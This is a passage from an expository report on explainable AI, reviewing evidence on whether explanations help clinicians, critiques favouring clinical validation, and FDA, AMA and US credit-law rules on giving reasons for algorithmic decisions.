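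GPT-4's reasoning might also remind a radiologist of a relevant medical fact without describing how GPT-4 produced its answer, so an improvement in accuracy does not prove that the explanation was faithful.

### When the reasons are wrong

Only one of these experiments used an explainer fitted to another model's outputs. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, studied a deep network that recommends insulin doses for patients in hospital with type 2 diabetes. Their explainer extends Shapley values from single inputs to pairs, so it can score the joint effect of, for example, an earlier dose and a glucose reading. Like Kernel SHAP, it finds the scores by a weighted regression, but with an added term for medical rules. It minimises

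(misfit to the network's outputs) + Σ λ*ₖ* × (violation of medical rule *k*).

The second term pulls the explanation towards what doctors expect, whether or not the network works that way. In one case, a patient's dose before lunch had been cut from 6 to 3 units and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explainer gave this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense. With the rules added, the explainer gave it as a reason for a higher dose, though the network had not changed.

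He and colleagues treat the original score as an error in the explanation, but the score may have accurately reflected a fault in the network. A panel of three specialists judged 52.5% of items fully correct without the rules and 74.3% with them, though these ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the network's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and the explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of an expert panel.

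| | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| With recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| With dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The error was significantly lower with the dose and explanation than without any help, but not significantly lower than with the dose alone. As in the melanoma study, the explanation always came last, so practice could account for part of the trend. Junior clinicians improved and senior ones barely changed, but each group had only four people, so one unusual clinician could make a large difference.

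In ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the scores among the inputs, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that the clinicians read the explanations and were not simply reassured by having them.

Whether the shuffled explanations led to worse doses is less clear. The researchers measured benefit by combining accuracy with confidence, and clinicians have good reason to become less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation. But the recommended doses still came from the same network, so a clinician who moved away from a good dose because of a bad explanation would have been misled.

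A convincing reason can also do harm, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They tested a language model that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the model's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

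The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians judged that a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others, so the sources were informative. But physicians who thought a source supported the model's answer were more willing to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
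| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor held firm | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. The physicians judged the sources after seeing the model's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have been readier to see support for it. Every physician saw sources, so the experiment can't show what they would have decided if they had seen the same answers without them. Still, the second row shows a serious problem for any explanation that quotes medical literature, because a doctor who sensibly checks whether a source supports an answer may be more easily misled as a result.

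### Trust and confidence are not accuracy

Researchers often measure trust, partly because a questionnaire is easier to run than a diagnostic test. Of the 140 studies in Strong, Rogers and colleagues' review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 57 measured trust, and 41 of these relied mainly on clinicians' self-reports. Higher trust is an improvement only if clinicians had trusted the model too little. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice when it was right, but also when it was wrong.

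Trust can also change with an explanation's format while accuracy stays the same. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners use a conversational AI to diagnose 40 simulated lung-disease patients. The AI's explanation appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. On a five-point scale, average trust ranged from 3.02 for tables to 4.17 for highlighted text. Accuracy ranged from 95.5% to 97.3% across formats, with no significant differences.

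The doctors had only three diagnoses to choose from and were nearly always right, so even a helpful format had little room to improve their accuracy. The study also had no version without an explanation for comparison. The AI's reliability did affect accuracy. When the researchers varied how often its suggestions were wrong, doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable version and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Doctors also worked faster with tables, averaging 88 seconds per case, compared with 106 with flowcharts.

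Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to which diagnoses to check. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians using a decision-support system were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the system than without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Their confidence did not depend on whether the system was right.

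Experiments on people outside medicine have had similar results. In one part of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's prediction made participants more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the AI's advice more often. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed, so participants could not use agreement to judge whether the AI was right. A doctor who sees a heat map and a written explanation that agree might be similarly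 reassured, even if both come from the same faulty network.

### Why the results differ

Heat maps did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour's study, while named skin features seem to have helped dermatologists a little. This is most likely because a dermatologist can check a named feature by looking at the lesion, whereas a heat map shows only a location. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on a model depends more on whether they can verify its claims than on whether it gives an explanation.

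The length of an explanation may also affect how much it helps. In an earlier study, Chanda and colleagues showed dermatologists every feature the classifier had detected, including those with low confidence scores, and found no significant gain in accuracy over showing the classifier's diagnosis alone. The later study showed only the feature with the highest confidence score. The researchers suggest that the longer explanations were confusing, but the later study also used a more accurate classifier and gave the dermatologists fewer other tasks.

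Strong and colleagues found similarly mixed results across the literature. Explanations or displays of uncertainty were prominent in 53 of the studies they reviewed. In 38 of these, researchers reported that features such as heat maps, similar cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. In 22, they found that some formats added to mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. The two numbers add up to more than 53, so some studies must have found both. A meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite, which was not limited to medicine, found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that explanations did not improve it further on average.

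Expertise has had no consistent effect. Junior clinicians gained most in the insulin study, but Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar results for radiologists with more and less experience. In the melanoma study, the correlation between experience and improvement was close to zero (−0.08). Küper and colleagues found that experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, which protected them from its errors but also led them to reject some of its correct answers. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found more consistent effects for other factors. In 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its recommendations, and in 9 of 10, wrong advice lowered their performance.

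The share of wrong advice can determine whether a study reports a benefit. In the *JAMA* trial, half of the predictions came from biased models, so the average effect of AI was negative with or without heat maps. If only one prediction in ten had come from a biased model and clinicians had reacted the same way, the trial's figures would imply an average gain of about 1.5 percentage points without heat maps and 3 points with them. A hospital could conclude from such an average that the explanations were working well, although clinicians still did badly whenever the model was biased.

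The average also depends on how hard the cases are. Chu's doctors were right about 96% of the time, whereas the physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of the cases they decided without AI. Doctors have the most to gain from advice on hard cases, but the advice may also be worst there. The AI model in the sepsis study performed well overall but less well on complex patients. An explanation that persuades doctors to follow such a model could help routine patients but harm complex ones.

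### From written cases to patients

Participants in these experiments generally could not examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, as a doctor on a ward can, so the experiments may overstate how often a wrong prediction would lead to a wrong treatment. On the other hand, participants were asked to use the explanation, which a busy doctor may not open. The dermatologists in the melanoma study had no patient histories and saw only lesions that had been suspicious enough for a biopsy, whereas most lesions in everyday practice are plainly harmless.

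Participants' beliefs about the AI may also differ. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which examined how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, did not tell participants whether anyone had tested the system. Its authors think participants probably assumed it was validated and error-free, and say clinicians often do the same when a hospital introduces a new system. Most of the experiments were also brief. A doctor who uses one model for a year might learn where it goes wrong, with or without explanations, or might stop checking it.

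*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to ordinary practice by having physicians interview a simulated patient by voice, some of them with an AI assistant. But this study also measured the physicians' diagnoses rather than health outcomes.

Among 26 studies of medical AI in treatment decisions, Strong and colleagues found four that measured clinical outcomes. For example, a randomised trial of decision support for asthma counted flare-ups, and a study of sepsis alerts measured deaths. These studies tested whole tools, so they cannot show what an explanation adds. None of the experiments on explanations described above followed patients, so there is no direct evidence here that explaining a model's output improves patients' health.

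Such evidence would be expensive to collect. A suitable trial would give two groups of clinicians the same model, show explanations to only one group, and follow both groups' patients. Suppose the explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, from 75.9% to 77.4%, as the heat maps for the standard model may have done. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 12,500 independent diagnoses in each group. It would need many more to detect an effect on patients' health, because not every wrong diagnosis changes what happens to the patient.

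## Why medical critics and regulators turn to clinical validation

Regulators can check whether an AI tool helps patients even if they cannot tell whether its explanations do. Babic, Gerke and colleagues took this view in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021). They wanted regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to worry less about whether anyone can explain a device's output and to rely more on good clinical trials, at least for some of the riskier devices. Their criticism is mostly of post-hoc explanations rather than interpretable models.

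### False understanding, instability and blame

Babic and colleagues say that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding". An explainer only approximates the black-box model, so the reasons it gives may not be the reasons for the prediction. Doctors who read them are likely to think they understand the model better than they do.

This describes LIME and surrogate trees well. But Babic and colleagues also count counterfactuals as post-hoc explanations, and a counterfactual can be exactly true of the model, as it was for the lactate alarm. A doctor can still misunderstand it by treating a fact about one altered case as an account of how the alarm works. So the charge of false understanding still holds, but whether an explanation misleads depends on what readers infer from it as well as on how closely the explainer matches the model.

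They also object that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and say that similar inputs should ordinarily get similar explanations. But a model can give similar inputs different outputs, and faithful explanations should then differ too. For example, if the alarm's threshold for lactate is 2.0 and two patients with low blood pressure have readings of 1.9 and 2.1, the alarm fires only for the second. Instability counts against an explainer when the model treats the two cases alike, or when the case hasn't changed at all. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's explanations changed when they reran it on the same borrowers, so the objection holds for at least one popular tool.

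The third charge is that explanations may not improve accountability. Supporters hope explanations will help investigators trace a mistake to its source, but Babic and colleagues reply that a rationale that only approximates the model can mislead investigators. A modern product may also chain together several black-box models, and investigators would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

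Suppose a model misses a case of pneumonia and the patient dies. Investigators with access to the model can rerun it on the stored X-ray and test what changes the output, so they need the image and the exact version of the model more than the heat map. Blame also depends on other facts, such as whether anyone had tested the model on patients like this one and why the hospital installed it. The heat map does matter as a record of what the doctor saw, because a doctor reassured by a misleading map has a different defence from one who never looked at the X-ray.

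Babic and colleagues add that requiring explanations could make devices less accurate. If regulators approved only models that an explainer can approximate reasonably well, developers might have to avoid the highly nonlinear models that do best on images and genetic sequences. Accuracy would suffer in this way only if the requirement were strict. A rule that accepted any explanation would not limit which models developers could use, but it would not keep out bad explanations either.

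One of their proposals is to let users request the model's output on variations of the input. They describe this as a different way of providing insight, but it is close to a counterfactual explanation, except that the doctor chooses the variations and sees the model's actual output.

### Justifying a decision about one patient

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that explanations can help describe how a model behaves in general, but argue that current methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map shows only a location, so doctors have to guess what the model detected there and may assume it was whatever they would have looked for.

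A heat map that doesn't show what the model used cannot support the decision, but the same is not true of every kind of explanation. In the melanoma study, dermatologists could check the named feature for themselves. The decision then rests on what the explanation prompted the dermatologist to observe.

Ghassemi and colleagues want rigorous internal and external validation to do what people expect explanations to do. Internal validation tests a model on cases held back from the data its developers used, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. Validation is more direct than an explanation because it compares the model's answers with what was actually wrong with the patients. But it produces averages, which a doctor has to apply to one person.

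Suppose a model is right for 92% of the 1,000 patients in a validation study, but for only 60% of the 50 who have had lung surgery. Its accuracy for the other patients is nearly 94%, so the overall figure does not reveal the problem. Even if a hospital checks the surgery group separately, with only 50 patients it can estimate the model's true accuracy for that group only as somewhere between about 46% and 73%. Validation can justify relying on the model for a patient only if the study included enough similar patients.

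How often a model's flags are right also depends on how common the disease is in the clinic. A model might detect 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clear 90% of patients without pneumonia. In a clinic where one in five patients has pneumonia, about 69% of the patients it flags would have the disease. In a clinic where only one in fifty has it, about 16% would. The heat maps could look the same in both clinics, so a doctor would need data about the clinic's own patients to learn how often the flags are right.

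"Validation" can mean several things, and critics of explanations need the more demanding kinds. According to Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, high accuracy on past records does not establish that a tool is useful for diagnosis. They call for tests at independent sites and on new patients, separate results for subgroups, studies of clinicians using the tool, measurements of its effect on care, and monitoring once it is in use.

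According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, Ghassemi also thinks explanations can help auditors monitor models for flaws and bias, while doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. For example, a warning that the developers trained the model on few patients over 80 would give a doctor reason to be careful with a patient of 85, even without an explanation of how the model reached its output.

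### What clinicians want from a reason

Many clinicians want more from an AI tool than a good track record. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study of cardiovascular professionals, starts from the premise that clinicians must be able to understand and verify the logic behind a prediction. Healthcare News' *AMA Adopts Policy Aimed at Ensuring Transparency in AI Tools* reports a similar argument from a council of the American Medical Association (AMA), that using a tool nobody can explain removes the clinician's training and expertise from the decision.

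One good objection to replacing reasons with a single accuracy figure is that doctors can use reasons to correct a prediction for an individual patient. A doctor may know that a patient's troponin is high because of kidney disease, which the model has no data on. If the doctor also knows that the model relied on troponin, they have grounds for discounting its prediction. A validation study can't supply that correction. But the correction works only if the explanation is faithful. If the model did not use troponin, the doctor will discount a prediction that may have been sound.

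The computer scientist Zachary Lipton questioned a related claim, that doctors will refuse to use models they cannot understand. In his 2017 paper *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, he argued that such claims were not enough to base a field of research on. He said researchers should first find out what exactly doctors won't accept, what they want instead, and whether that is reasonable.

Doctors' stated opinions of AI also don't reliably predict how they use it. In research that Ghassemi presented, experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their final decisions as much as advice they believed came from a person. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that the share of US physicians using some type of AI tool in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. This is evidence against the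 idea that doctors reject AI in general until someone explains it, but the figure covers every kind of tool, so it doesn't show that they accept unexplained diagnoses.

### Consent, responsibility and fair shares

Some ethicists and lawyers argue that patients cannot properly consent to care, or hold anyone responsible for it, if nobody can explain how a machine reached its judgment. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, *Michigan Law Review*, 2026) begins with a patient whose doctor reports that a scan shows no tumour. Weeks later the patient learns that an algorithm ruled out cancer. US courts already treat a change of surgeon or a trainee's participation as relevant to consent, and Rodriguez argues that a substantial contribution from AI is relevant for the same reason.

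Rodriguez proposes that doctors should have to tell patients when AI has meaningfully contributed to a diagnosis or treatment decision, but should not have to explain how it works or offer care without it. On this view, consent requires knowing who or what made the judgment. An accurate list of SHAP scores would not meet that requirement if nobody had told the patient that a model was involved.

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* similarly suggests that explaining an algorithm's mathematics might not meet the needs of patients and doctors. A patient choosing between surgery and medication would want to know how often the model is wrong about people like them and what happens if it is. Validation can provide this information, which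 feature attributions do not contain.

Responsibility is harder to settle through clinical validation, because a doctor who orders an operation has to be able to defend it, and "the model recommended it" sounds like a poor defence. But doctors already act on laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not explain, and they defend those decisions by citing the test's known error rate and the patient's other findings. They could defend relying on a well-validated model in the same way, but not a model that nobody has tested on similar patients, even if it came with a plausible explanation.

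The case for requiring reasons is stronger when patients compete for treatment. Babic and colleagues imagine using a model that predicts kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. They think fairness requires clear procedures and reasons, set in advance, even if this makes the decisions somewhat less accurate. *“Just” accuracy?* also argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. But a post-hoc explanation could not show that the hospital had applied the same rule to everyone, so Babic and colleagues recommend an interpretable model for such decisions.

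### Useful simplifications

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends post-hoc explanations on different grounds, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics object that explainers misrepresent the models they describe. Fleisher replies that scientists often gain understanding from idealised models, which are deliberately false in some respects. The ideal gas law, for instance, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract one another:

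*PV* = *nRT*.

The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Real molecules do both, but the law still helps people understand why a sealed container may burst when it gets hot. Similarly, a surrogate or a LIME fit may still give some understanding even if it is inaccurate in places.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an approximation can never give understanding, but it doesn't show that a particular explainer does. Physicists know which facts the gas law leaves out and roughly when the omission matters. The error is far below 1% for air at ordinary pressure, and engineers switch to a different equation at very high pressure, where the law fails. A doctor who receives five SHAP scores usually doesn't know the reference population or how much the scores would change with another sample, and so can't tell whether the simplification is harmless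 for this patient.

The comparison also supports a narrower use than justifying a diagnosis, because even a good idealisation helps people understand the model without providing evidence that the model's diagnosis is correct.

### Reliability without reasons

Other philosophers argue that doctors can be justified in using a model without any explanation of its outputs. Alex London defended this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) by noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. London, as quoted in *“Just” accuracy?*, wrote that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine." Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or wrong, so London gives more weight to careful evidence that an intervention works.

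In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process that produced it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from formal testing, checks that the results hold up under different assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They treat what a doctor should do as a separate question, because a reliable prediction that a treatment will extend a patient's life doesn't settle whether the patient would want it.

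Babic and colleagues also compare medical AI with drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know the FDA has approved it and other experts have examined it. Babic and colleagues think doctors could trust medical AI in the same way.

The comparison with drugs has a weak point, because a hospital's new scanner might change a model's accuracy but not a drug's chemistry. Ghassemi gives the example of a pandemic that makes a model's predictions wrong before anyone has updated it. Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, argues that opacity is a problem in medical machine learning partly because it can make ensuring that a model works in new settings harder. Grote compares post-hoc explanations, reliance on reliability alone, and interpretable design, and considers interpretable design the most promising.

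These objections show that a model needs repeated testing, but not that a post-hoc explanation would detect a decline in its accuracy. If a new scanner makes every image slightly darker and the model becomes less accurate, the heat maps may look much the same, while a monthly comparison of its predictions with confirmed diagnoses would show the decline. An explanation could still help an engineer work out why accuracy fell.

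Holding AI to the standard for drugs would also require more of developers than the law often does. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who trusts such a device because the FDA has cleared it is therefore relying on less evidence than the comparison with drugs suggests.

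### What the FDA requires

A substantial proportion of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 2021 were black-box models, according to Babic and colleagues. The agency has no general rule that a device must provide a post-hoc explanation before it can be sold. Explanations matter more in determining whether the FDA regulates a piece of software as a medical device.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set the boundary for when clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients, is regulated as a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for the FDA, lists four criteria that software must meet to avoid this regulation.

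1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or provides recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

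Most of what the FDA recommends for meeting Criterion 4 is documentation that a developer could write once for all patients, rather than explanations of individual outputs. In guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and any problems, such as missing data. The FDA adds that professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. These recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

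In one example, the FDA comes close to asking for a feature attribution. A program uses a patient's records and latest mammogram report to list options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reported a summary of its performance. It still fails Criterion 4, partly because the doctor cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendations. The other reasons are that the developers have not adequately disclosed the program's inputs or given enough detail about the development and validation data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply elsewhere.

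A SHAP chart would name such variables. The FDA's recommendations under Criterion 4 do not forbid post-hoc explanations or specify how faithful they must be, so a developer could supply a list of variables that changes on every run and argue that it had provided the information described in the example. But a chart would not fix the other two faults, so an explanation alone would not free this program from regulation.

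For many software tools, adding an explanation would not change how the FDA treats them. The table shows whether it could in the FDA's examples.

| Software | FDA's treatment | Could an explanation change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram, without showing the key variables | Regulated device | Yes, together with fuller disclosure of inputs and data |
| Highlights abnormalities in a medical image and assesses their severity | Regulated device | No, because it analyses an image |
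| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Regulated device | No, because the decision is urgent |
| Predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours | Regulated device | No, because the decision is urgent |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Not needed to change it, but doctors must be able to review the basis |

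The heat maps and the lactate alarm discussed earlier would therefore not change the software's status, however good the explanations were. The heart-failure model that predicts readmission within 30 days is harder to classify. The FDA treats software that predicts heart-failure hospitalisation from data such as daily heart rate as a device, partly because it supports urgent decisions. A 30-day prediction from hospital records seems less urgent, but the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

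The FDA excludes urgent decisions because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It reasons that a doctor in a hurry cannot properly consider other information. This is sensible, but it doesn't show whether a doctor with plenty of time can use an explanation to catch an error. The clinicians who saw heat maps from biased models mostly could not. Developers can check this with usability tests, and the FDA says some may need to.

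Criterion 4 also gives developers an incentive to add explanations, because software that includes one and the required documents may avoid FDA review if it meets the other criteria. The developer still has to describe its validation studies, but no FDA reviewer has to assess them before doctors start using the product. Babic and colleagues want evidence of safety and effectiveness to count for more than explanations, but for some borderline software, an explanation may help the developer avoid having a regulator check that evidence.

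### International principles and a British commission

In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on how to tell people about AI devices. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines a model's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, and "explainability" as how well a person can understand that logic. The regulators consider this information valuable to provide when it is "available and easily understood".

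That condition permits opaque models, since a developer whose model has no available logic can provide other information. The principles also leave room for post-hoc explanations, because they refer to the basis of an output "or other information" that explains how the device reached it, and they set no test of whether the explanation is faithful to the model. A developer can always produce a LIME chart, and these charts are often easy to understand, so a chart that misdescribes the model could still meet the wording.

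In their good-practice principles, the regulators also ask for much information that doesn't depend on an explainer, including known biases, ways the device fails, confidence intervals for its outputs, and groups of patients missing from the data. These facts would help the doctor with the 85-year-old patient. The principles are considerations for developers, so they don't create a legal duty to provide any of this information.

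On 10 September 2026, the MHRA also published a review's recommendations for future British rules, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). In the foreword, the two doctors who chaired the commission write that any technology "has to prove its worth", and they ask for evidence of its benefits, safety and downstream consequences. They also report that the public wants human oversight and clear accountability. They neither endorse nor reject post-hoc explanations in the foreword, but an explanation could not provide this evidence by itself. The recommendations are for a future framework, and manufacturers do not currently have to follow them.

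### The American Medical Association's position

The AMA asks for more explanation than the regulators do. In June 2025 its delegates adopted a policy that AI used in clinical care should normally be explainable and come with data on safety and efficacy. Robeznieks reports that, under the policy, exceptions should be rare and justified, and developers must still provide the safety and efficacy data. The policy also says that explainability must not replace other ways of establishing safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials.

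The AMA therefore agrees with Babic and Ghassemi that an explanation cannot replace clinical evidence, but unlike them, it expects an explanation as well. Its policy permits post-hoc explanations that meet its definition of explainability. Under that definition, a qualified human must be able to interpret the device's explanation of how it reached its output and act on it. A false explanation could easily be clear enough to act on. But the definition refers to how the device reached its output, so an assessor could reasonably insist on evidence that the explanation is faithful.

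As the AMA describes the policy, an independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical society, should decide whether an algorithm is explainable rather than accept the developer's claim. Under the policy, a developer's wish to protect intellectual property should also not outweigh the need for explainability. The third party could rerun the explainer, remove the factors listed in its explanation and see whether the model's output changes. However, the policy does not prescribe these tests, and the AMA cannot compel manufacturers to submit to them.

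The AMA's older policies, reprinted in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026), put more weight on validation. Under these policies, insurers should pay for clinical AI only if it has clinical validation and high-quality clinical evidence. Developers should disclose where their data came from, how the tool performed in the intended population and at similar practices, and how they monitor it after sale. Gold also proposes that hospital doctors meet regularly to review what happened to every patient whose care involved an AI recommendation. These meetings would add local evidence, though a small hospital might need years to see enough patients to detect a moderate fall in accuracy.

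Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025) reports that the American College of Radiology supported a resolution requiring transparency in how models make decisions. AMA delegates did not adopt it in 2025 because the AMA already had policies on the subject. In 2026 the AMA agreed to work with regulators, developers and medical societies on standards for validation and explainability in decision support, which suggests that the 2025 definition had not settled what a developer must show.

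The AMA's demands are more specific when an insurer uses AI to refuse payment for treatment. Its *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* says the AMA will press for laws requiring insurers to give doctors and patients the "specific clinical logic" behind the refusal, the evidence it rests on and the tool's version history. The AMA also wants audits at least once a year and whenever the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change materially. Like a rejected borrower, the patient needs to challenge the refusal, and knowing the tool's average accuracy was high would not help them identify which part of their own case to dispute.

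## What the law requires lenders and other deciders to explain

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to require US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision. European law has newer rights to an explanation, which reach beyond credit but are less clear about what the explanation must contain. None of these laws mentions SHAP, LIME or surrogates, so lenders that use them depend on how courts and regulators interpret words such as "accurately" and "actually".

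### The reasons in a refusal letter

Regulation B, the binding rule that implements the ECOA, requires the reasons a lender gives for denying credit to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit.

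The regulator's official interpretations of Regulation B are commentary, but a lender that follows them in good faith has a defence if an applicant sues. Under these interpretations, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see why it matters. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

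The letter is therefore a short list of factors, much like the top of a SHAP chart. Some explainers can list the wrong factors. A surrogate tree may imitate a lender's model perfectly while using postcode where the model uses income, and a letter based on the tree would then break the rule. The conditional version of SHAP can also name factors the model never scored, but the version that takes values from reference cases names only scored factors, so it meets this part of the requirement.

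Choosing the principal reasons is harder. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, two SHAP runs on the same refused application produced entirely different lists of the top three factors. Listing all six would be safer than sending either list alone, but according to the official interpretations, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

Regulators have long accepted some ambiguity of this kind. The official interpretations allow two ways of choosing reasons from a credit score, along with any method that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for three factors and the pass mark is 70.

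| | Payment history | Income | Age of accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 25 | 15 | 80 |
| Average of those who just passed | 28 | 27 | 16 | 71 |

This person's largest shortfall is 20 points on payment history when compared with all applicants, but 12 points on income when compared with those who just passed. The lender may put either reason first. For a model that only adds up points, these shortfalls are the SHAP values with the sign reversed, as long as the reference group is the same. SHAP therefore has a strong legal basis for a simple scorecard, but it is unnecessary there because the lender can calculate the shortfalls directly from the points. A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender would have to argue that SHAP gives "substantially similar" results without having anything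 to compare them with.

### The 2022 circular

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. A lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence.

The circular deals with post-hoc explanations in one endnote. The CFPB wrote that these methods approximate models, that lenders must still be able to "validate the accuracy of those approximations", and that this may not be possible with less interpretable models. A lender could therefore use SHAP if it could show that the resulting reasons were accurate for its model, but the CFPB did not specify a test or a minimum level of accuracy.

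A lender has the model, so it can test whether the factors listed in an explanation affected the score. For a sample of refusals, it could replace the value of each listed factor with one typical of approved applicants and check whether the score rises more than when it does the same for unlisted factors. It would have to change factors together as well as separately, because two factors that are each enough for a refusal can hide each other's effect. It would also need to generate each explanation again to check whether the reasons stay the same.

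The CFPB was right to warn that validation might fail, but the outcome will vary by model. FinRegLab's tests suggest that validation can succeed even for some complex credit models. A lender that has tested its explainer on its own model has a much better argument than one that cites the popularity of SHAP.

### What remains after the withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use for refusal letters. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it now wants to issue guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It said it was also cutting back enforcement, and did not think anyone's reliance on the guidance was a reason to keep it. The bureau said many of its documents had gone beyond the law, but did not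 single out the circular on complex algorithms. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

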